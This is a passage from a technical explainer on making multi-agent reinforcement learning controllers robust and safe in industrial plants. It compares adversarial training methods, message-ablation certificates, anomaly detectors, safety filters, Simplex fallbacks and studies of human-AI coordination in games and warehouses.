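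According to the abstract, the method outperforms the best existing ones and still performs well when there are no disturbances. If so, it would avoid one of the main drawbacks of adversarial training. The group also developed critical-agent testing, so it has experience with strong attacks, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Interaction-breaking training

Lee and colleagues' method trains a team to keep working when its members can't observe or influence each other as usual. Each training run has four steps:

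1. The algorithm randomly splits the team into two groups, the first no larger than the second. The first group is sometimes empty, so that the run has no such disturbance.
2. It sets some of each agent's readings to zero. It chooses the readings with the highest mutual information with the other group's actions, which are usually the ones that show what that group is doing.
3. With a certain probability, it replaces the first group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to the second group's actions.
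4. The agents learn from the result with an ordinary algorithm such as QMIX.

The maximum probability in step 3 rises by 10% whenever the team succeeds at least 80% of the time, so training becomes harder as the team improves. On the StarCraft map 8m, when one marine is separated from the other seven, the method blanks 35 of that marine's 80 readings. For the pumps, blanking a pressure reading would resemble the failed gauge on the list of disturbances.

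Blanking readings also worked better than altering them. On 8m, the team trained with blanked readings won 88.4% of its battles, compared with 78.1% when training added random noise to the same readings and 38.5% when it used gradient errors. (The paper says these figures are for tests with one agent disabled, but the 88.4% matches its result for the interaction-breaking test instead.)

### How seven teams compared

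Lee and colleagues tested their method and several others on six StarCraft maps. Every team started from a QMIX model that had trained for one million steps, and then trained for ten million steps. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and used new disturbances for the tests. On 8m, the win rates and training times were:

| Training method | No disturbance | Gradient errors (FGSM) | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One agent disabled | Training time |
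|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 53 hours |
| Gradient errors (FGSM) | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% | 21.9% | 55 hours |
| Learned adversary (ATLA) | 92.7% | 90.3% | 39.6% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 129 hours |
| ERNIE | 96.9% | 90.7% | 26.7% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 55 hours |
| Many evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 98.1% | 90.9% | 33.3% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 111 hours |
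| Wolfpack | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% | 103 hours |
| Interaction-breaking | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 59 hours |

In the three columns for disturbances that were also used in training, the team trained with that disturbance did best. Training with one disturbance also gave some protection against others, since every method improved results with gradient errors. But with interaction-breaking disturbances, the teams trained on other disturbances did almost as badly as ordinary QMIX. The learned adversary took more than twice as long to train as ordinary QMIX, and its team did worse than the ordinary one when an agent was disabled.

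That column is the most relevant to a plant, because controllers sometimes stop working. Interaction-breaking training also helped on a larger map with ten agents, where the team won 58% of its battles with two agents disabled, compared with 27% for the Wolfpack team and 1% for ordinary QMIX. On a map with only three agents, the interaction-breaking team won 25% of its battles with one agent disabled, although no other team won more than about 3%. Training can't make up for the lost agents if too few remain for the task.

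The comparison somewhat favours interaction-breaking training, because Lee and colleagues chose two of its settings for each map. On 8m they chose them with one agent disabled, the same kind of test that the table reports. The protection was also weaker in a newer version of the game that varies the starting positions and the types of soldier. Under interaction-breaking disturbances, teams trained this way won 33 to 50% of their battles there, compared with 5 to 11% for ordinary QMIX. A plant's starting conditions vary too, so the high win rates on the fixed maps may overstate how well the training would protect a plant.

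### Defences that later tests overcame

Each new training method usually comes with a test that earlier methods fail. The lowest and highest win rates on the six maps under interaction-breaking disturbances were:

| Defence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient errors (FGSM) | 1.0% | 24.0% |
| Learned adversary (ATLA) | 0% | 24.0% |
| ERNIE | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| ROMANCE | 1.0% | 39.2% |
| Wolfpack | 0% | 26.2% |
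| Interaction-breaking | 78.3% | 91.7% |

Wolfpack disturbances had already cut the ERNIE and ROMANCE teams' wins on 8m to about a third of their battles or fewer, and the SAJA tests lowered the rewards of several other teams trained to be robust. Only interaction-breaking training did well in the table, but it is the newest method, and its own developers ran the test. Wolfpack training would have looked similarly strong in 2025. As with tuning, the engineer should therefore keep some disturbances back for the final test.

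### Deciding from small subsets of messages

A certificate avoids this cycle by proving a limit that holds for every disturbance within the budget, including untested ones. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) provides one for agents that exchange messages. Each agent in a team of $N$ receives $N-1$ messages, and an attacker may change up to $C$ of them in any way. The agent doesn't know which ones are false.

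The method, Ablated Message Ensemble, uses message ablation, meaning the agent leaves out most of the messages each time it calculates an action. During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and a random subset of $k$ messages. In use, it calculates an action for every possible subset of that size. It then takes the median if the actions are numbers, such as motor speeds, or the most common action if they are separate options, such as lower, hold and raise.

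For the median to be safe from the attacker, more than half of the subsets must be clean, meaning that they contain no corrupted message:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The left side counts the clean subsets, and $\binom{N-1}{k}$ counts all of them. With nine messages, two of them corrupted, there are seven clean messages to choose from:

| Messages in each subset | All subsets | Clean subsets | Share clean | Votes that guarantee a clean subset's support |
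|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% | 50 |

Most subsets are clean only if each contains one or two messages. Suppose each contains two, the 21 clean subsets give motor speeds between 58% and 62%, and the other 15 all give 100%. The average would be about 77%, but the median would stay between 58% and 62%.

For discrete actions, the agent instead counts votes from subsets of the messages. With subsets of two, the corrupted messages can influence at most 15 votes, so any action with 16 or more has support from at least one clean subset. The agent can check this at every step. Subsets of three could also meet this condition if at least 50 of the 84 agreed on an action, even though most of them contain a corrupted message.

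Sun and colleagues tested the method in a simulated supply network, where ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they observe. Each distributor receives nine messages, as in the example. They also tested it in a game in which nine agents search for food. When the method used subsets of two messages, corrupting one or two messages made little difference to the reward. With three corrupted, the certificate no longer applied, but the method still did better than both ordinary and adversarial training.

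In these tests, agents given adversarial training were no more robust than agents given ordinary training. Under strong attacks, both kinds sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

### What the certificate doesn't cover

The certificate covers only the messages. If the agent's own gauge is wrong, every subset uses the same false reading, and the vote can't correct it. The certificate also doesn't cover sticking valves, changes in the plant or harmful actions by other agents. If a faulty network switch corrupts five of nine messages, it violates the assumption that fewer than half are corrupted.

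Even within these limits, the chosen action may be poor. For motor speeds, the method guarantees only that the chosen speed lies between the lowest and highest speeds that clean subsets suggest. If some clean subsets suggest 20% and others 80%, the median could be 50%, which might be worse than either. When the controller chooses among separate options, an option can meet the guarantee with the vote of a single clean subset. The clean messages therefore need to contain overlapping information that leads to similar actions.

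Sun and colleagues also derive lower limits on the total reward. When the agent chooses among separate options and the vote condition holds at every step, its reward can't fall below the lowest it would earn with random clean subsets. For numerical actions, the limit is lower by an amount that depends on the environment. Both guarantees apply only to reward, so they don't set a maximum for a physical quantity such as the pressure in a pipe.

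The method can't help the two pumps because their controllers exchange no messages. Even if they did, each controller would receive only one message, so the certificate couldn't allow for a corrupted one. To tolerate one corrupted message, each controller must receive at least three, which requires at least four agents.

Other certificates cover an agent's own observations. One type calculates how much the network's value estimates can change within the error budget. Suppose an agent rates "hold" at −10 and "raise" at −11, and an error of up to 0.05 bar can change each estimate by at most 0.4. In the worst case, "hold" falls to −10.4 and "raise" reaches −10.6, so the agent still holds. If an error of up to 0.1 bar could change each estimate by 0.8, there would be no certificate because the two ranges would overlap. The agent might still hold in practice, since calculated ranges for a deep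 network are often wider than the real ones.

Another type, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input and combines the resulting outputs. Some certificates hold only with high probability. Sun and colleagues point out that an earlier ablation method for classifying images guarantees a single decision in this way, and that the probability would shrink over many time steps. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being covered, a controller that acts once per second has only a 2.7% chance of being covered for a full hour. Their own method also gives only a high-probability guarantee when there are too many subsets to evaluate and the agent samples them instead.

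### What robustness costs

A robust team may perform worse when there is no disturbance. In Han and colleagues' two-state game, the robust policy, which is random, scores 50 with or without the adversary, while the ordinary policy scores 100 without it and 0 with it. If the adversary is present in fewer than half of all runs, the ordinary policy scores higher on average. An engineer might still choose the robust policy if a score of 0 meant damaged equipment.

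The StarCraft results show little sign of this drop in normal performance, but the undisturbed win rates on 8m were all above 92%, so there was little room for differences. Results in other games were mixed. Without disturbances, M3DDPG scored 2.12 in the game physical deception, compared with 3.03 for MADDPG, though it did slightly better than MADDPG in two others. With smaller subsets, message ablation can withstand more corrupted messages, but the agent has less information and normally performs worse.

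Training with disturbances can also make a controller too cautious. If pump 1's controller trains as if pump 2 might fail at any moment, it may run its pump faster than necessary and waste electricity. Very strong disturbances can prevent the team from learning its task. Lee and colleagues found that the final team was less robust when training disturbed too many agents or blanked too many readings. It therefore makes sense to start with mild disturbances and strengthen them as the team improves.

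Training time varied widely between methods on the four maps where Lee and colleagues measured it. ERNIE took about 8% longer than ordinary QMIX on average, and interaction-breaking training took 18% longer. ROMANCE, Wolfpack and the learned adversary each took more than twice as long as QMIX. These methods also have extra settings to adjust, and ordinary settings still matter, since Li and colleagues' tuning improved ERNIE too.

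*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that trying to approximate or list every threat takes a lot of computing and can itself reduce robustness. It proposes a general penalty based on mutual information instead, so that the team doesn't have to prepare for each threat separately. For a plant with a definite list of likely faults, it still seems sensible to include those faults in training. For the pumps, the engineer could use:

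| Disturbance on the list | What to include in training |
|---|---|
| Gauge drift or shared calibration error | Constant errors that an adversary chooses at the start of each run |
| Gauge failure | Runs in which one reading stays at zero |
| Stuck pump | Runs in which one pump ignores its controller |
| Pump wear | The worst loss of capacity up to 10% |
| False readings below the alarm limit | An adversary that can change both readings every second |
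| Takeover of one controller | An adversary that sets one pump's speed |

Training cannot solve some of these faults. If both gauges read 0.05 bar too high, the controllers may receive exactly the same readings as when the pressure really is 0.05 bar higher. Any policy then has to respond the same way in both cases. To distinguish them, the plant needs another source of information, such as a flow meter or a third pressure gauge with its own calibration.

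## Detecting disturbances and limiting harm during operation

A third pressure gauge helps only if software compares its reading with the other two. That comparison is the innermost of several layers that engineers can put around a learned team to catch disturbances that its training didn't prepare it for. From the policy outward, the layers are:

| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
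| Sensor cross-check | A gauge that disagrees with the others | Errors that all gauges share, and errors below the alarm limit |
| Anomaly detector | An agent that acts unlike itself | Small departures from normal behaviour |
| Limits on each action | Extreme or sudden commands | Slow changes, and actions that do harm only in combination |
| Safety filter | Joint actions that would break a limit, according to a plant model | False readings, a wrong model, an agent that bypasses the filter |
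| Fallback controller | Further bad decisions by the learned team | Faults in the sensors and valves it shares with the team |
| Safety instrumented system | A dangerous value of a variable it measures, whatever the cause | Harm that crosses none of its limits |

Several layers can fail together if they rely on the same gauge.

### Checking the sensors

Comparing two gauges on one pipe can show that one is wrong but not which one. If there are three gauges, the controllers can use the middle reading. For example, if the gauges read 4.0, 4.1 and 0 bar, the middle reading is 4.0, so the failed gauge does almost no harm. A calibration error shared by the gauges would still make the middle reading wrong. Checking the pressure against pump speed and flow can reveal that error, because a given speed and flow should correspond to a certain pressure.

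Software can also try to repair false readings. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* proposes detecting disturbed observations and cleaning them before the policy uses them. In a plant, such software might remove a real change in pressure as if it were an error, so it should raise an alarm whenever its corrections persist.

### Predicting what the other agents will do

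If an intruder takes over a controller, all the gauges may still be correct, but the controller's actions will probably look odd to anyone who knows how it normally responds. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), from the KTH group that tested the learned microgrid controllers, use this to let the agents monitor each other.

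Each agent runs a detector for every other agent whose actions it can observe or infer. The detector is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. It uses the observing agent's own observations to predict the other agent's next action as a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance shows how uncertain the prediction is and which parts of the action usually change together. The network learns from normal runs after the policies are trained, so engineers can add it without retraining the agents.

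The detector then compares the actual action $a$ with the prediction $f$ and calculates a normality score:

$$z = \log\frac{f(a)}{\max_x f(x)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

The score is 0 if the action equals the predicted mean and becomes more negative as the action moves away from it. Dividing by the highest value of $f$ adjusts for the confidence of the prediction. If the prediction is correct, the score has mean $m = -d/2$ and variance $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of values in the action. The mean and variance stay the same even as the predictions change from step to step, so the detector only needs to detect a lasting shift in the score's mean.

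It does this with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method that adds up departures from the expected average:

$$c_t = \max\left\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\right\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score, and $w$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when $c$ exceeds a threshold. A second sum, with $m$ and $z_t$ swapped, detects scores that stay unusually high, which means the actions follow the predictions too closely.

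Suppose pump 1's detector predicts that pump 2 will run at 60% speed, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Because each action is a single value, $m$ is −0.5 and $\sigma$ is about 0.71. If pump 2 runs at 61%, the score is −0.125, and with $w$ = 0.5 the sum falls by about 1, but not below zero. If it runs at 66%, the score is −4.5 and the sum rises by 5.2. With a threshold of 10, two such steps in a row set off the alarm. The pump controllers in our example don't receive each other's speeds, so the engineer would first have to supply those speeds.

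### How well the detector worked

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated games. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package, in Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball, and Tag and World Comm are chase games. In each test, an attacker replaced one agent's actions, and the attack counted as detected if any other agent raised an alarm. The table gives the team's average reward and, in brackets, the detector's AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

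| Game | No attack | Actions trained to harm the team | Random actions | Actions shifted by one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

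The detector was almost perfect against the most harmful attack in every game. It detected these attacks in fewer than five time steps on average, with a very low false-alarm rate, although the average excludes any attacks it missed. It also worked when two agents were attacked.

The researchers' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can go partly undetected. In World Comm, random actions reduced the reward by 19%, which the researchers call negligible, and the AUC was only 0.677. In Tag, random actions did almost as much harm as the trained attack and were clearly harder to detect. A plant could therefore lose a good deal of performance before this detector raised an alarm.

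The covariance matrix was important. Treating the parts of each action as independent lowered the AUC for random actions from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. The allowance $w$ also needs careful tuning, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 in Multiwalker lowered the AUC for random actions from 0.99 to 0.55.

An earlier version, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives each possible action its own probability. It worked well in StarCraft, but it can handle continuous actions only if they are first divided into steps. Even with three steps for each of nine values, the network needs 3⁹ = 19,683 outputs, compared with 54 for the Gaussian version. The earlier version was still better than the Gaussian one at detecting gradient-shifted actions in both chases.

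A Gaussian has a single peak, so it doesn't suit every controller. Suppose pump 2 always runs at either 20% or 80%, equally often, and pump 1's observations don't show which. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, so the detector would rate 50%, a speed that pump 2 never uses, as the most normal. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a centralized detector may then work better. They also checked that the average score in normal runs was close to $-d/2$, as the theory predicts, but that check can't rule the problem out, because both normal speeds in this example score exactly −0.5, the predicted average.

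### Ten detectors and 86 false alarms a day

Suppose a plant has ten detectors that each test once a second, and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The number of false alarms per day is

$$10 \times 86{,}400 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 86,$$

or one about every 17 minutes. If a real fault occurs once a week, there are about 605 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm also handed the plant to a fallback controller for ten minutes, the learned team would be out of action for more than a third of the day.

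Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 864,000 per test. Another option is to require two alarms in a row. If successive tests were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 116 days but delay detection by one second. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because an unusual but harmless condition often lasts for several seconds.

The number of detectors also grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of ten agents monitors the other nine, there are 90 detectors and, at the same false-alarm rate, 778 false alarms a day. Kazari and colleagues found that all observers of an agent can share one trained network without losing accuracy, which cuts the number of networks from 90 to ten. The plant still has to test 90 sets of scores, but it could ignore an alarm until at least two observers agree.

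Dán frames the choice of threshold as minimizing the expected delay before detection, for the worst possible starting time, while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen limit. The published tests don't show whether the Gaussian detector could meet a plant's limit. They used 500 runs for each condition, and even if no normal run had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% per run at 95% confidence. With runs of 125 one-second steps, as in Pistonball, that would allow up to about four false alarms a day.

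Detection also helps only if the plant can respond well. In one comparison in Dán's 2025 talk, a team under attack won none of its games without a defence and 36% when it detected the attack and responded. The best of the other defences won 35%, and an "oracle", presumably a team that was told about the attack, won 75%. Better detection could probably have prevented many of the losses.

### Limits on size and rate

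A limit on each action needs no detector and raises no false alarms. If software lets a pump's speed change by at most 2 percentage points per second, a sudden command to go from 40% to 100% takes 30 seconds to carry out, which gives the other layers time to react. The limit also slows the pump when it needs to change speed quickly, so the engineer has to set the limit with emergencies in mind.

These limits don't stop an agent from moving slowly in the wrong direction. They also apply to each agent separately. One pump at 80% may be safe, while two at 80% put too much pressure on the pipe. Limiting both to 60% would prevent this but would waste capacity whenever one pump is off.

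### Filtering the joint action

A safety filter instead checks what the agents' actions would do together. One common type uses a *control barrier function* $h(x)$, which is positive when the plant state $x$ is safe and zero at the limit. For a pipe with a limit of 6 bar, $h$ could be 6 minus the pressure. The filter accepts a joint action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 per second, the pressure may rise by 0.1 bar per second at 5 bar, by 0.02 at 5.8 bar, and not at all at 6 bar.

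Suppose each percentage point per second of acceleration, in either pump, makes the pressure rise by 0.02 bar per second. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two accelerations, the condition at 5 bar is

$$0.02\,(u_1 + u_2) \le 0.1, \quad \text{or} \quad u_1 + u_2 \le 5.$$

If the policies propose 4 and 3, the total of 7 is too high, so the filter chooses the closest permitted pair, 3 and 2.

This calculation needs both proposals in one place. To avoid that, engineers can give each agent a share of the allowance. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, write the joint condition as $b + \sum_i G_i u_i \ge 0$ and agent $i$'s part of it as

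$$\theta_i\, b + G_i u_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

Here $b$ is the allowance, $G_i$ is the effect of agent $i$'s action, and $\theta_i$ is that agent's share of the allowance. Adding up the agents' conditions gives the joint condition again. For the pumps, $b$ is 0.1 and each $G_i$ is −0.02, so with equal shares each pump may accelerate by up to 2.5.

A *shield* does a similar job for discrete actions, such as open and closed. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compared one central shield that checks every joint action with several shields that each cover part of the team. Both approaches kept the agents safe during training, and the several shields worked better for large teams.

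A filter can act only on the readings and the plant model it has. If the gauge reads 0.2 bar too low, a filter with a limit of 6 bar will let the pressure reach 6.2 bar. The engineer can allow for this by setting the limit at 5.8 bar, but only if the error can't exceed 0.2 bar.

### Safe separately, unsafe together

Separate filters can fail in the tank described earlier, which overflows if both inlet valves are open. When both valves are closed, each valve's filter allows it to open because opening that valve alone is safe, so both open and the tank overflows.

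The filters can prevent this if they follow shared rules, set in advance, about what each agent may do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that divides a central shield into local ones that need no communication. For the tank, one local shield might let valve 1 open while another keeps valve 2 closed. This is safe, but if valve 1 sticks shut, it has the same weakness as the fixed roles described earlier.

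Agreed shares also protect the plant only if every agent stays within its share. If an intruder makes pump 2 accelerate by 10, pump 1 must slow down by 5 to meet the joint condition, but its filter still allows it to speed up by 2.5.

Agents can also reach situations where no action satisfies every filter. For example, the middle of three vehicles in a warehouse aisle may be able to avoid the one ahead only by braking, but if it brakes, the one behind will hit it. The three vehicles can't all stay safe, even though any two of them could avoid each other. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, call such situations "leaky corners", a term from earlier research, and note that finding them without redoing the whole safety analysis is an open problem. Their method trains the agents to avoid crowded situations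 where conflicts are likely, and the filter deals with the most urgent pair first. They tested it in simulation and on small drones.

Sah and Keshavan measured how common such conflicts are by simulating teams of 6 to 12 vehicles with different acceleration limits, each with its own filter. With equal shares, the filters had no valid solution at 51% of control steps, and vehicles came too close in 118 of 160 runs. When an algorithm chose the shares at every step, the figures fell to 6.2% of steps and 24 runs (15%), which is still far too many runs for a layer meant to guarantee safety. The algorithm also needs the whole team's state, so it brings back some of the dependence on communication. The researchers deliberately made the traffic dense, so a well-planned warehouse should have fewer conflicts.

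Many safety filters check only the next step. The filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) instead checks whether every vehicle could still brake safely to a standstill. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies shortened the median travel time by 14% without a collision. The safety guarantee assumes cooperative vehicles, communication without delays and an exact model of how the vehicles move. It also assumes that stopping is safe. This is usually true in a warehouse, but stopping a cooling-water pump can make a chemical reactor overheat.

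### Fifteen seconds to save a tank

When filters can't find a safe action, or a detector finds that an agent can't be trusted, a fallback controller can take over. For the two pumps, the fallback could be an ordinary PID loop on each pump.

Suppose a learned agent holds an inlet valve open, the level in a tank rises by 2 cm a second, and 30 cm remain before it overflows. Detection and takeover together can take at most

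$$\frac{30\ \text{cm}}{2\ \text{cm/s}} = 15\ \text{seconds}.$$

If the fallback controller needs 8 seconds to take over and close the valve, the detector has 7 seconds left. A detector that averages ten one-second readings would be too slow, however accurate it is. An operator who first has to work out what is wrong would probably also be too slow.

Basing the switch on the level itself is therefore safer. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture as a design for high-assurance process control. It combines an advanced controller, a simpler verified one and a module that switches between them. The switch must happen while the plant is still in a *recoverable* state, from which the simpler controller can keep it safe. In our tank, the level must be at least 8 × 2 = 16 cm below the top. According to *A Distributed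 Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly add a margin for how far the state can move in one time step. With one-second steps, that adds 2 cm, so the switch happens 18 cm below the top, regardless of why the agent held the valve open. The detector then has 6 seconds to give an earlier warning.

For a team, the calculation has to use the fastest rise that all the agents can cause together. If another agent could open a second inlet and double the rate to 4 cm a second, the switch would have to happen 36 cm below the top, so it would already be too late for a tank with only 30 cm left.

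The fallback controller usually has to be simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation, which allows a more complex fallback such as model predictive control. In either case, the fallback can't close a valve that is stuck open, and a false level reading also affects it if it uses the same sensor as the main controller.

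The engineer must also decide how many agents to switch to backup policies. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a method in which only some of the agents switch. But if only pump 1 switches to a PID loop, pump 2's policy has to work with a controller it wasn't trained with. The recovery tests should therefore include such mixed teams.

Returning control to the learned team also needs a rule. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the simpler controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version retrains the neural controller during operation and can then switch back to it. In a plant, retraining would produce a controller that nobody has tested as a whole. A more cautious rule would return control to the original team only after the plant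 has been stable for some time and someone has found the cause of the problem.

### The safety instrumented system

If everything else fails, the safety instrumented system shuts down the dangerous part of the process. On the tank, it could be a separate level switch that closes a separate inlet valve. If the valve takes 3 seconds to close, the switch must trip at least 6 cm below the top, or 12 cm if two inlets can be open. The system doesn't depend on the neural networks, because it responds only to the level.

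The learned agents and the safety system must not share a level sensor, because a single false reading could then both mislead the agents and prevent a safety shutdown. As at Fadhili, the plant's existing safety functions should stay active, and the agents should be unable to change those functions' limits or switch them off.

A shutdown is also costly and can disturb neighbouring units, so the learned team shouldn't rely on it in normal operation. Functional-safety standards base their requirements for the safety system partly on how often it has to act. If the agents regularly push the level close to the limit, they may invalidate the assumptions behind the safety system's design, even if it works every time.

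### Quality, energy and wear

Limits on pressure, temperature and level don't protect product quality, energy use or equipment. A distillation column can stay within all its safety limits and still make a product too impure to sell. Two pumps can work against each other at a safe pressure and waste electricity, or change speed so often that their bearings wear out early. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in driving, where safety filters mostly prevent collisions and don't check whether the vehicle can still complete its trip.

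A plant therefore needs separate checks for these losses, such as laboratory samples, electricity use per tonne of product and valve movements per hour. The losses usually build up over hours or weeks, so the checks can average many readings and raise fewer false alarms than a detector that must respond within seconds.

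## Working with operators and co-workers

Operators have to act on those checks, and on many sites other people work among the machines. Industry 5.0's human-centric aim covers both groups. People who supervise learned controllers, such as control-room operators, need to see faults early enough to correct them. Learned agents that work alongside people, such as vehicles that warehouse pickers load, must still cooperate when a person does something unfamiliar.

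### Why agents fail with unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, so nothing favours the rule that people use. Suppose two warehouse vehicles train this way and learn to keep right when they pass each other, so they never collide in training. If a person with a cart keeps left half the time, the vehicle will block the person in half of their meetings, although keeping to either side would work if both did the same.

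Self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones, because an opponent's mistake usually helps the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games. An agent that plans for a reward of 3 in the competitive game gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake, while an agent that plans for 8 in the cooperative game gets only 1 when its partner makes one.

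They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it on a plate. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated person. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one and waited there while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept going in one direction and collided with people until the people gave way.

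*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes a similar failure. When people put plates on several counters, some trained agents stood still in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could do every remaining step.

Worst-case training may teach an agent to work alone, because the worst possible partner is one that sabotages the task. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines adversarial training with a generative model of partners, which can limit the search for difficult partners to those that at least try to cooperate.

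### Training with models of people and varied partners

Carroll and colleagues addressed this problem by training a new agent to cook with an imitation of a person. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a network that predicts what a person would do next. This network was the agent's partner during training. They used the other half of the recordings to build the simulated person for the tests.

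The researchers also recruited 60 people online, and each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Agents trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in two. The advantage was smaller than with the simulated person, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents. A plant that measures only output could miss this problem, because the workers may be doing all the adapting. A test should also measure how often people have to wait or give way.

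An imitation of experienced staff may be a poor model of a new employee, so another remedy is to train with many different partners. One common method trains several agents from different random seeds and keeps half-trained versions of them to represent less skilled people. However, Kang, Lee and colleagues argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) that more varied partners often don't make agents reliable with unseen ones. In preliminary tests in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained with two older methods of this kind performed worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. Agents trained with partners that had human-like limits on perception and movement did not, but the planned study with real people had not yet been done.

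In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a simpler game with unfamiliar partners and locations, an agent trained by self-play in many environments scored about half as much as theirs.

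Other researchers train the agent to recognize which strategy its partner is using, as in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025). *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise. All four studies in the table used real participants:

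| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60, one type of agent each | Training with a human model beat self-play and a population of agents |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 25 | In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with CoMeDi than the average with an expert human partner |
| *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* | 119, some later excluded | Higher team scores than two other methods |
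| Zhang and colleagues | 73, six types of agent each | Higher scores than five other methods, including CoMeDi; participants found the agent more adaptable and less frustrating |

Zhang and colleagues' result is especially encouraging because their agent had never trained in the test kitchens, while four of its five competitors had. But these were short games in which the penalty for a collision was a few points, so they don't show how an agent should behave near a person it could injure.

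### Warehouse robots and simulated pickers

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, study a more industrial task. Vehicles carry orders around a warehouse, and human pickers meet them at the shelves to load the items. In the best version for larger warehouses, a learned manager assigns each vehicle and picker to a zone, and each then chooses a location there. The researchers, most of whom worked for the warehouse supplier Dematic, compared learned teams with two rules that the company uses. The figures are order lines (an item and its quantity) picked per hour:

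| Warehouse | Pickers / vehicles | Vehicles follow a picker | Pickers stay in zones | Best learned team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 / 8 | 901 | 784 | 1,053 |
| Medium | 6 / 12 | 1,098 | 982 | 1,242 |
| Large | 8 / 16 | 1,230 | 1,124 | 1,371 |
| Two linked halls | 4 / 16 | 568 | 677 | 804 |

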